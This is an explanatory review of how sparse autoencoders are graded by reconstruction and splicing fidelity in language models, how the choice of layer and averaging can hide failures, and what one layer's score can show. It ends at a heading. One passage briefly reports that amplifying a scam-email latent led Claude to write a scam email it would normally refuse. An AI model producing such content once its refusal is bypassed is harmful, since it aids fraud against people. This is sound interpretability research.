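# Layer choice and single-layer fidelity tests for sparse autoencoders

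## What a fidelity score measures at one layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, hoping to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few meaningful directions. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody has a list of the directions a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's directions against the correct ones. Instead, they mostly grade an SAE by what is lost when its reconstruction of an activation replaces the original. This is a fidelity test, and it usually covers a single layer.

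### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every position predicts the token that comes next. At each position it carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, in two steps: attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position alone. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

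$$h^{(\ell+1/2)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+1/2)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell+1/2)}),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The interpretability group Bau Lab credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing this picture. For fidelity tests the important point is that there is no way round the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Whoever replaces the vector at one layer, at every position, replaces everything the earlier layers had to pass on.

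The vector has only 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than the vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, and a large enough sample of activations might reveal those directions.

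An SAE is an attempt to learn them. Lieberum and colleagues, whose *Gemma Scope* is a Google DeepMind release of SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of length $n$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$ and ranges from about 16,000 to about a million in *Gemma Scope*. Each entry is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly, the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the rest. Lieberum and colleagues say "latent" where earlier papers said "feature", because a unit the SAE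 learns need not be a feature of the model.

Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

in which $S$ penalises active latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity against the price of error. SAE designs differ mainly in how they get sparsity:

- L1 SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' activations, which makes latents switch off but also shrinks the ones that stay on.
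- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents at each token, set the others to zero, and need no penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero whenever it falls below a threshold learned for that latent, and penalise the number still active, so the count can vary from token to token.

Shrinkage in L1 SAEs affects how to interpret their scores. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. With a single latent, a true activation of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the SAE outputs 1/2, so the reconstruction is off by half even though its direction is exactly right.

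This kind of SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with few active features. Its training loss doesn't include the model's predictions, so its effect on the model's output must be measured separately.

### Scoring the reconstruction

Sparsity comes first, because any reconstruction score means little without it. The usual measure is L0, the average number of latents active per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

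For the reconstruction itself, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error by the error of a trivial rival that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_x \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train their SAEs on a different normalised error, which divides squared error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean. If the activations share a large common component, this denominator is larger than the FVU's, so the same error looks smaller.

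### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

A low FVU doesn't show whether the part the SAE missed matters to the model. The model may ignore much of what the SAE gets wrong, or depend heavily on a component that adds little to the variance. Researchers test this by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the model's predictions with cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The procedure takes three runs over the same text.

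1. In the clean run, the model processes the text untouched. This gives the loss $CE_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and, at each position, a probability distribution $p$ over the next token.
2. In the spliced run, the model computes as normal up to the chosen layer. At every position the experimenter takes the activation $x$, passes it through the SAE and puts $\hat{x}$ in its place. The remaining layers then run with their weights unchanged, which gives a loss $CE_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ and a new distribution $q$.
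3. In the ablated run, the experimenter wipes out the activation at the same layer, usually by putting in a vector of zeros. The resulting loss, $CE_{\mathrm{abl}}$, stands for having no information from that layer at all.

Lieberum and colleagues average over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and leave out special tokens such as padding and the marker that opens a sequence. From the three runs come the standard scores:

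$$\Delta\text{loss} = CE_{\mathrm{SAE}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}},$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\mathrm{abl}} - CE_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{CE_{\mathrm{abl}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta\text{loss}}{CE_{\mathrm{abl}} - CE_{\mathrm{clean}}},$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \text{ averaged over positions,}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Delta loss is the damage in nats. Loss recovered is the share of the ablation damage that the reconstruction avoids, so an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% against zero ablation and a perfect one scores 100%. KL divergence compares the whole predicted distribution before and after the splice, whichever token came next.

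Early SAEs considerably degraded the performance of the models they were spliced into. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) spliced an L1 SAE into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, which raised the model's perplexity on the Pile, a large public text corpus, from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the delta loss was ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats. They took this as confirmation that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer.

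### The ablation baseline

Loss recovered is the easiest of these scores to read but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how much ablating the layer raises the loss. Suppose a model has a clean loss of 2.00 nats, and splicing an SAE into one layer raises it to 2.10. If ablating that layer raises the loss to 12, the SAE avoids 9.9 of the 10 nats of damage and recovers 99%. If ablation raises the loss only to 4, the SAE avoids 1.9 of 2 nats and recovers 95%. The spliced model predicts equally well in both cases, giving the correct next token about 10% less probability (in geometric mean) than the clean model does.

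So the percentage, unlike delta loss, depends on how much worse the model performs without the layer. This makes loss recovered awkward for comparing layers, since the baseline differs from layer to layer. High percentages are also easy to reach in the residual stream, where zero ablation nearly breaks the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet the spliced model's loss was one that a language model would reach with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this compute equivalent because a raw difference in nats gives little sense of scale, which is a fair criticism of delta loss too.

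Some papers rescale KL divergence in the same way. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses a KL score of one minus the ratio of the SAE's divergence to the divergence under zero ablation, so this score also depends on the baseline. Others change the baseline. Ognev and colleagues, for example, use the mean activation, while most papers use zeros.

### Where the scores disagree

Within one layer, FVU and output damage do tend to move together. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking reconstruction error to both KL divergence and delta loss when they held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. The relation could break when they changed the number of active latents after training. It is also loose across models. Ognev and colleagues trained a dedicated SAE on each of four language models of roughly a billion parameters and reported three scores for each:

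| Model | Variance explained | Loss recovered (mean ablation) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.807 | 0.937 | 0.399 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.812 | 0.971 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.868 | 0.970 | 0.246 |

The SAEs for Llama-3.2 and OLMo-2 explain almost the same share of the variance, but splicing in the Llama SAE shifts the model's predictions about 50% more than splicing in the OLMo one. Gemma-3 has the best reconstruction, while Qwen3's output is the best preserved. The percentages can also hide changes that are clear in KL divergence. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the dedicated Qwen3 SAE with one that shares its latents across all four models, loss recovered fell only from 0.974 to 0.958, but KL divergence rose by two thirds, from 0.186 to 0.309.

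Delta loss and KL divergence can differ because delta loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and improvements at one position can cancel declines at another. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and the clean model gives each of them probability 0.5 at two positions. After the splice, the model gives the correct token 0.8 at one position and 0.3125 at the other. The average loss is unchanged, so delta loss is zero, but KL divergence averages about 0.15 nats because both predictions have changed.

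Delta loss can even be negative. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, train one SAE on activations from several layers and choose the splice layer separately for each token. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 latents active, they report a delta loss of −0.20 and a loss recovered of 1.03, which means the spliced model predicted the text better than the original model did. That may be useful, but it is still a departure from the original, so a score above 100% should not be counted as extra fidelity. The rule that picks the layer also uses the gradient of the true next token's log-probability. Zeng and colleagues respond that the activation going into the SAE depends only on the preceding text. That is true, but the choice of layer still depends on the token being predicted.

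### Three things that papers call faithfulness

The word "faithful" is common in this literature and has at least three meanings. An SAE can be faithful in *rebuilding the activation*, which FVU measures, or in *preserving the output*, which delta loss, loss recovered and KL divergence measure. Its latents can also be faithful in *matching what the model itself represents and computes with*, which none of the scores above measures.

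*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses "faithfully" in three senses that are easily confused: how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how well it preserves the model's behaviour, and how well its units represent the network's internal state. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups both FVU and KL divergence under reconstruction fidelity. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) introduces loss recovered as a measure of faithfulness, then treats a high score as evidence that the SAE has captured the features most salient to the model's predictions. But a high score shows only that $\hat{x}$ carries enough information for the later layers to predict well, whatever directions were summed to produce it.

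It is clearer to use "fidelity" for how well an SAE preserves the activation and the model's output, and "faithfulness" for the claim about what the model represents and uses. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may not recover the model's own features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly random baselines come close to trained SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues noted that latents learned from activations could in theory reflect structure in the training text alone, with no bearing on the network's function. So they tested individual latents separately. When they set a latent that was active on Arabic script to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They still took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a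 convenient description after the fact.

### What one test fixes

Every fidelity score is specific to a model, layer, site within the layer, SAE width, L0, text and metric. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, is typical of current practice. Its main tests use layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It trains the SAEs on 50 million tokens of the Pile, tests them on OpenWebText, another web corpus, and reports explained variance and loss recovered at several levels of L0.

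Those two layers come from the *SAEBench* protocol, and other researchers also choose layers by convention. Zeng and colleagues test their single-layer baselines at layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about three quarters of the way through, citing standard practice. Gao and colleagues, however, chose a layer near the end of the network because they expected it to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. They used a layer five sixths of the way into GPT-4 and three quarters of the way into GPT-2 small. Fidelity differs between layers, so a score from any one of these layers may not hold at other depths.

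Delta loss also depends on the site. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and found roughly similar FVU at all three sites but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that a single block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in the block's output is a small error in what later layers receive.

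Width and L0 determine how hard reconstruction is. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every activation, but we would learn nothing from it. More active latents also make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison requires holding L0 equal or plotting fidelity against L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained the same way.

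SAEs are by default evaluated on text from the same distribution as their training data, as in Lieberum and colleagues' work. Reports of loss recovered also need to state the baseline. *Aligned Training* computes it against zeroed activations, while Ognev and colleagues compute it against the mean, so a score of 96% does not represent the same result in both papers.

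## Three views on what one layer's score can show

Researchers usually use a fidelity score for more than describing the SAE they measured. They also use it to choose between training methods, to vouch for whole collections of SAEs, and sometimes to argue that SAEs show how a model works. People who disagree about single-layer tests often have claims of different scope in mind.

### Four claims of rising scope

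The narrowest claim is that an SAE is good at one layer and on one kind of text. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trains SAEs with about 115,000 latents on 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of spatial tasks, roughly three tokens per latent. On the first two task families, the SAEs explain between 99.6% and 99.96% of the variance. This supports a claim about spatial tasks in English, Chinese and Arabic, but gives no reason to expect the same on newspaper articles.

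A wider claim is that one method beats another. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than other designs did at the same sparsity. They also ran the comparison on GPT-4. But the claim that TopK is better also covers layers and models that nobody tested.

A research group that releases SAEs for many parts of a model claims, at least implicitly, that the set as a whole is good. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates such a set for Qwen3-4B. Reconstruction is strong in the residual stream and at the attention outputs, but explained variance is notably lower at the MLP outputs of intermediate layers. A test at one residual-stream layer would have missed the weaker SAEs at the MLP outputs.

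The most ambitious claim is that *SAEs describe this model faithfully*, meaning that their latents match what the model represents and uses. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized production model from Anthropic, and admitted that they had no rigorous way to check this. Testing more layers and texts clearly bears on the other three claims, but less clearly on faithfulness, because that claim is about individual latents and a fidelity score measures only their sum.

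### A good layer as a test bed

Much SAE research is about methods, and many researchers treat one well-chosen layer as enough for that. Before Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in 2024, SAE work on modern language models normally used a single residual-stream layer. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but only layers 5, 12 and 19 have SAEs with a million latents, and only layer 12 has SAEs of all seven widths.

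Researchers usually choose a layer based on what they expect to find in it. Gao and colleagues chose a late layer this way, and Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. Templeton and colleagues worked in the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so SAEs take less compute to train and run. It also eases a problem they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds one feature out of pieces from several layers. An SAE in the residual stream receives the earlier layers' pieces already added together. A more empirical method is to train probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, and put the SAE at the layer where they perform best. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* does this separately for each task family.

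None of these reasons implies that the chosen layer is typical, but a test bed need not be typical. Suppose the score of method $m$ at layer $\ell$ breaks down as

$$s_{m,\ell} = \mu + a_m + b_\ell + c_{m,\ell},$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $a_m$ is the general merit of the method, $b_\ell$ is how easy the layer is, and $c_{m,\ell}$ is whatever is peculiar to that method at that layer. Comparing two methods at the same layer gives

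$$s_{A,\ell} - s_{B,\ell} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{A,\ell} - c_{B,\ell}).$$

The ease of the layer cancels out. Even if fidelity varies enormously with depth, a ranking from one layer will hold at every layer as long as the last bracket is small compared with the difference in merit. This seems to me the best argument for the test bed, and it depends on a quantity that researchers can measure.

Mendoza-Smith offers a recent chance to measure it. His Expander SAE is a TopK SAE that saves storage by allowing each decoder direction only $d$ non-zero entries, in positions fixed before training. His main site is layer 3 of Pythia-70M, where the residual stream has 512 entries, and he replicates the main trend at a few other layers and in three other models. With 64 active latents and three training runs per cell, the share of loss recovered against zero ablation was as follows:

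| Pythia-70M layer | Expander, d = 7 | Expander, d = 50 | Expander, d = 200 | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.883 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.947 |
| 5 | −0.347 | 0.036 | −0.163 | −0.550 |

The four SAEs rank in the same order at layers 1 and 3, although the standard SAE's lead over the smallest Expander shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13. At layer 5, the last in the model, the order changes and the standard SAE drops from first to last. Splicing it in raises the loss from 3.44 nats to about 11.7, which is higher than the 8.75 nats from ablating the layer entirely.

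Mendoza-Smith attributes the failure to the model's final stage rather than to any one SAE design, so he leaves layer 5 out of his main comparison and reports it in an appendix. This is a reasonable defence of the test bed, because when all four SAEs break the model, their order is weak evidence of which method is better. But it also means the layer 3 ranking doesn't help anyone who needs an SAE for the last layer.

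A second comparison from the same paper is harder to dismiss because its SAEs work. Mendoza-Smith shrank the standard SAE until it had as many learned values as the Expander. At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the Expander recovered 0.10 to 0.21 more of the loss than the shrunken SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, the shrunken SAE led by 0.060 to 0.115, and it led by a smaller margin at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B. He traces most of the reversal to the encoder. When he replaced both encoders with a slower search for the best latents, the gap at layer 12 of Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.007 for the smaller SAE size, but only from 0.115 to 0.082 for the larger. The Expander's advantage depended on where he measured it, but the model changed along with the layer, so layer choice alone can't explain the reversal.

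Training settings alone can make a comparison between methods depend on the layer. Lieberum and colleagues note that the raw length of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, and they rescale activations before training so that one sparsity setting works across all of them. Without rescaling, a method tuned at one layer may lose at another only because its settings no longer fit.

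### What coverage costs

The practical argument for using a single layer is that covering many layers takes a lot of compute and storage. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens of activations from one site at one layer fill about 100 tebibytes.

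Comparing methods multiplies the compute needed, because the SAEs have to be trained first. Two methods at five levels of L0 across 26 layers require 260 SAEs, and training each on 4 billion tokens takes over a trillion tokens in total. Someone who wants to try a dozen variants of a method can't train a full set for each one. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had.

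The argument is weaker for small models. Mendoza-Smith trains on 200,000 tokens per layer, and a single A100 GPU extracted the activations for his main site in about 40 seconds. At this scale, saving compute is a poor reason to skip any of Pythia-70M's six layers.

It is weaker still for testing. Suppose a researcher takes one finished residual-stream SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and tests it on five kinds of text, with the sample that Lieberum and colleagues use, 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The spliced runs cover

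$$26 \times 5 \times 2{,}048 \times 1{,}024 \approx 2.73 \times 10^{8} \text{ tokens}.$$

Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, and this one has 2.6 billion parameters, so the total is roughly

$$2 \times (2.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.73 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}.$$

A GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about four hours. The clean runs add 4%, since each text needs just one clean run for all layers. Computing loss recovered also requires ablated runs, which roughly double the total.

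Training a single SAE of the smallest width in Gemma Scope takes more compute than the spliced runs for all 26 layers on five kinds of text. An SAE of that width, trained on this model's residual stream, has 16,384 latents and about 75 million parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 4 billion tokens require $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, not counting the compute used to produce the activations. The compute needed for training can explain why a layer has no SAE, but not why a researcher with an SAE for every layer would test only one of them.

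### One cell of a grid

The claim that SAEs work for Gemma 2 2B covers all of its layers and any text people give it. Researchers who stress this see a single-layer test as one cell in a grid of layers by kinds of text. The testing example above has 130 cells. Whether the SAEs are *usually* good depends on the average over the grid, weighted by how often each case comes up, while whether they are *reliably* good depends on the worst cell. A good score in one cell sets no lower limit on the score in the worst one.

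Much of the case for this view comes from safety work. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will stay safe in deployment. They write that this requires the analysis to hold off-distribution, on inputs unlike those it was based on. They trained their own SAEs only on text, which included none of the human–assistant dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. They found it encouraging that some latents responded to images as well as text, and that a latent for security vulnerabilities responded to both vulnerable code and abstract discussion of the subject. However, these results concern individual latents and don't measure how much of an unfamiliar activation the SAE preserves.

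Another reason to train SAEs at many layers is circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers and finally the output. Lieberum and colleagues consider a comprehensive suite of SAEs essential for this, because an explanation that spans many layers needs a usable SAE at each one. Cross-layer superposition is a further reason. A middle-layer SAE receives only the parts of a feature that earlier layers have written. If later layers write the rest, Templeton and colleagues believe that researchers cannot properly interpret the feature from the middle layer alone.

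The choice of text can affect a layer's score even within a narrow field. For the first spatial task in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, the unexplained variance is 0.04% in English and 0.35% in Chinese, nearly nine times as much. Both figures are tiny, so the gap may have no practical importance, but a test only in English would have missed it.

Researchers can't fill the whole grid, because width, L0, site and random seed add further dimensions, but they can sample cells from it. Widely separated cells are likely to be more informative than neighbouring ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes this approach. It examines how far SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same latents, and repeats the test at two additional layers per model with five seeds each. A separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, which also measures the loss after splicing,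 uses layers 3, 12 and 23, close to the start, middle and end of the 24-layer model. Whether three layers are enough depends on how smoothly fidelity changes between them.

### Fidelity as the wrong target

Some researchers think fidelity is the wrong thing to measure, so filling in every cell of the grid would not satisfy them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) states that good reconstruction does not by itself establish that an SAE has learned useful features. The paper introduces an SAE called BeFOND and evaluates it in other ways. One test checks whether the SAE recovers known directions in synthetic data. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier performs on each of 113 tasks when it uses only one or five latents. RAVEL, a benchmark of targeted edits, tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute that the model represents while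 leaving others unchanged.

The case for such tests starts from the purpose of SAEs. Gao and colleagues point out that people train a language model for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its latents, not its reconstructions. In their experiments, allowing more active latents, which makes reconstruction easier, also made the latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens, but other measures of quality improved, including how well single latents matched known concepts.

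Templeton and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty based on the tanh function improved their proxy metrics but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they could not identify. They also got useful results with modest fidelity. Their SAEs may have explained as little as 65% of the variance, yet when they amplified a latent for scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that partly random baselines come close to trained SAEs on output fidelity. Given these results, a high score seems to be weak evidence about the latents.

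The difficulty with this view is deciding what to measure instead. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and the newer tests sometimes give conflicting results. In the BeFOND experiments, the differences between methods are smaller when the probe can use five latents instead of one, and some rankings change with SAE width.

Fidelity scores can also help rule claims out. If splicing in an SAE makes the model's predictions much worse, then its reconstruction has lost or distorted something the model needs, and it can't be a complete description of that layer. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence against a complete description than a good score is for one. Individual latents may still be sound despite a poor score, as the scam-email example suggests.

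### What each view infers from one layer

Suppose an SAE scores well at a single layer on text like its training text. The three views support different conclusions:

| Claim | One layer as a test bed | One cell of a grid | Fidelity as the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| This SAE is good here | Yes | Yes, for this layer and this kind of text | It reconstructs well here; its latents need separate tests |
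| Method A beats method B | Provisionally, if the margin exceeds the variation between training runs | At this layer only | A reconstructs better; its latents may or may not be better |
| This set of SAEs is good | The training recipe can work; the other SAEs are unknown | No, since the other layers and texts could differ | No, and good scores at every layer would not change this |
| SAEs describe this model faithfully | No | No | No |

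None of the three views supports a claim of faithfulness from one layer's score, and they differ mostly on the two middle rows. Researchers can hold more than one of these views. In one paper, Templeton and colleagues trained at a single layer, asked for analysis that holds off-distribution, and called their training objective a proxy. These positions are compatible because each concerns a different claim.

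The rest of the disagreement depends on empirical questions. One is how much fidelity changes with depth, and whether the ranking of methods changes too. If only the scores change, a single layer can still serve as a test bed for comparing methods. Another question is whether the damage from replacing several layers together matches what their separate scores would predict, since SAEs that are good individually could still fail when used together. It also matters whether fidelity on familiar text carries over to unfamiliar text. Finally, if SAEs with quite different latents can reach the same high fidelity, even a complete grid of good scores would not show which of them, if any, has found the directions the model uses.

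## How measured fidelity changes with depth

A depth profile is a plot of a fidelity score against layer, for one model and one set of SAEs. If a profile is flat or changes slowly, one layer's score is a fair guide to the others. Some published profiles change slowly, but at least one has a sharp local failure, and in several models much of the shape comes from how researchers compute the score.

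### Mostly smooth profiles

The broadest evidence that fidelity changes smoothly with depth comes from Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues plotted fidelity against L0 for SAEs at each site in roughly evenly spaced layers of the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and the 9B model, which has 42. They measured fidelity on text like the training text, and they describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying. A failure confined to two or three neighbouring layers could fall between the layers they plotted, but they also released scores for every SAE, so other researchers can check for one.

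Later releases include Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and Llama Scope, a set for Llama-3.1-8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares a sample of these SAEs on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, using 128-token contexts and excluding the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The table gives residual-stream FVU at three depths, with L0 in brackets.

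| Model and SAEs | Latents | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 16,384 | layer 6: 0.186 (76) | layer 12: 0.206 (82) | layer 22: 0.248 (72) |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 16,384 | layer 9: 0.228 (114) | layer 21: 0.181 (127) | layer 35: 0.251 (122) |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope 2 | 16,384 | layer 7: 0.061 (58) | layer 13: 0.124 (61) | layer 22: 0.200 (62) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 32,768 | layer 6: 0.404 (31) | layer 16: 0.371 (32) | layer 27: 0.420 (29) |

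The late layer has the highest FVU in every row, but the difference between layers varies a lot by model. In Gemma 3 1B, FVU more than triples between layers 7 and 22, while in Llama-3.1-8B the best and worst layers differ by about 13%. The middle layer, a common choice for single-layer tests, has the lowest FVU of the three in two models and the second lowest in the other two. The ratio of late to middle FVU ranges from 1.13 in Llama-3.1-8B to 1.62 in Gemma 3 1B, so no fixed correction would convert the middle layer's score into the late layer's.

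Output damage can change much more abruptly near the end of a model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splices TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active, into the residual stream of Pythia-1.4B and measures the loss on WikiText. The spliced loss is 3.252 nats at layer 3, 3.230 at layer 12 and 3.671 at layer 23, the last layer. The clean loss is the same for every layer tested, so delta loss must be 0.44 nats higher at layer 23 than at layer 12, and only 0.02 higher at layer 3. Someone who tested only layers 3 and 12 would have found almost no change with depth. The increase at layer 23 looks like a milder case of what happened at the last layer of Pythia-70M, where Mendoza-Smith's SAEs failed outright.

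### A local failure in Qwen3-1.7B

The clearest exception to smooth change appears in the middle layers of a model with an SAE at every layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, from a team at Alibaba, describes JumpReLU SAEs for all 28 layers of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. The SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. The team trained them on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and tested them on held-out text from the same corpus in contexts of 1,024 tokens.

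Residual-stream SAEs at layers 0 and 1 preserve most of the model's original performance. SAEs at layers 2 to 4 preserve much less of it, and fidelity then gradually improves from layer 5 to layer 27. Variance explained stays substantial at every depth, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed the drop at layers 2 to 4.

The team suggests that the earliest layers hold simple local features, which are easy to reconstruct, and that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes them. Because the MLP-output SAEs have a similar profile, the team thinks the dip comes from the model's computation rather than from one site. This is plausible, but the SAEs at both sites were also trained with the same learning rate, batch size and target L0 at every layer. If those settings suit layers 2 to 4 poorly, they could cause the dip at both sites. Retraining the SAEs at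 these three layers under several settings would help distinguish the two explanations.

Averages make such a failure easy to miss. To study sparsity, the team averages each score over all 28 layers and reports that a larger L0 generally reduces the damage to the model's predictions, with little effect on variance explained. The per-layer values of delta loss appear only as curves, so some invented numbers will have to show what averaging does. Suppose delta loss is 0.05 nats at 25 layers and 0.50 at the other three. The average is

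$$\frac{25 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.50}{28} \approx 0.098 \text{ nats},$$

which is what a set of SAEs with a delta loss of 0.098 at every layer would also score. The first set contains three SAEs that are ten times worse than their neighbours, and the second contains none. Now suppose a larger L0 lowers delta loss at the three bad layers from 0.50 to 0.35 and changes nothing elsewhere. The average falls by 16%, although 25 of the 28 SAEs are no better than before. Reporting the median and the worst layer next to the average would make both cases visible.

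Testing three layers would probably have missed the dip as well. Three layers drawn at random from 28 include at least one of layers 2, 3 and 4 with probability

$$1 - \binom{25}{3}\Big/\binom{28}{3} = 1 - \frac{2300}{3276} \approx 0.30.$$

Researchers usually choose layers by convention, so whether they find the dip depends more on those conventions than on the odds for a random choice. Gemma Scope has its widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at layers 5, 12 and 19, which correspond to about layers 5, 13 and 21 of a 28-layer model. Testing only those layers would miss the dip. Layers 3, 12 and 23 of Pythia-1.4B correspond to about layers 4, 14 and 27, and testing those would only just have found it.

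Even six layers may be too few to catch a failure that affects only a few neighbouring layers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 of the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B. These span the model's depth but skip layers 2 to 4. Catching every failure that spans three neighbouring layers requires testing at least every third layer, which means nine SAEs in a model of this size. If a released set already has an SAE at every layer, it is simpler to test them all.

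### Which site costs more

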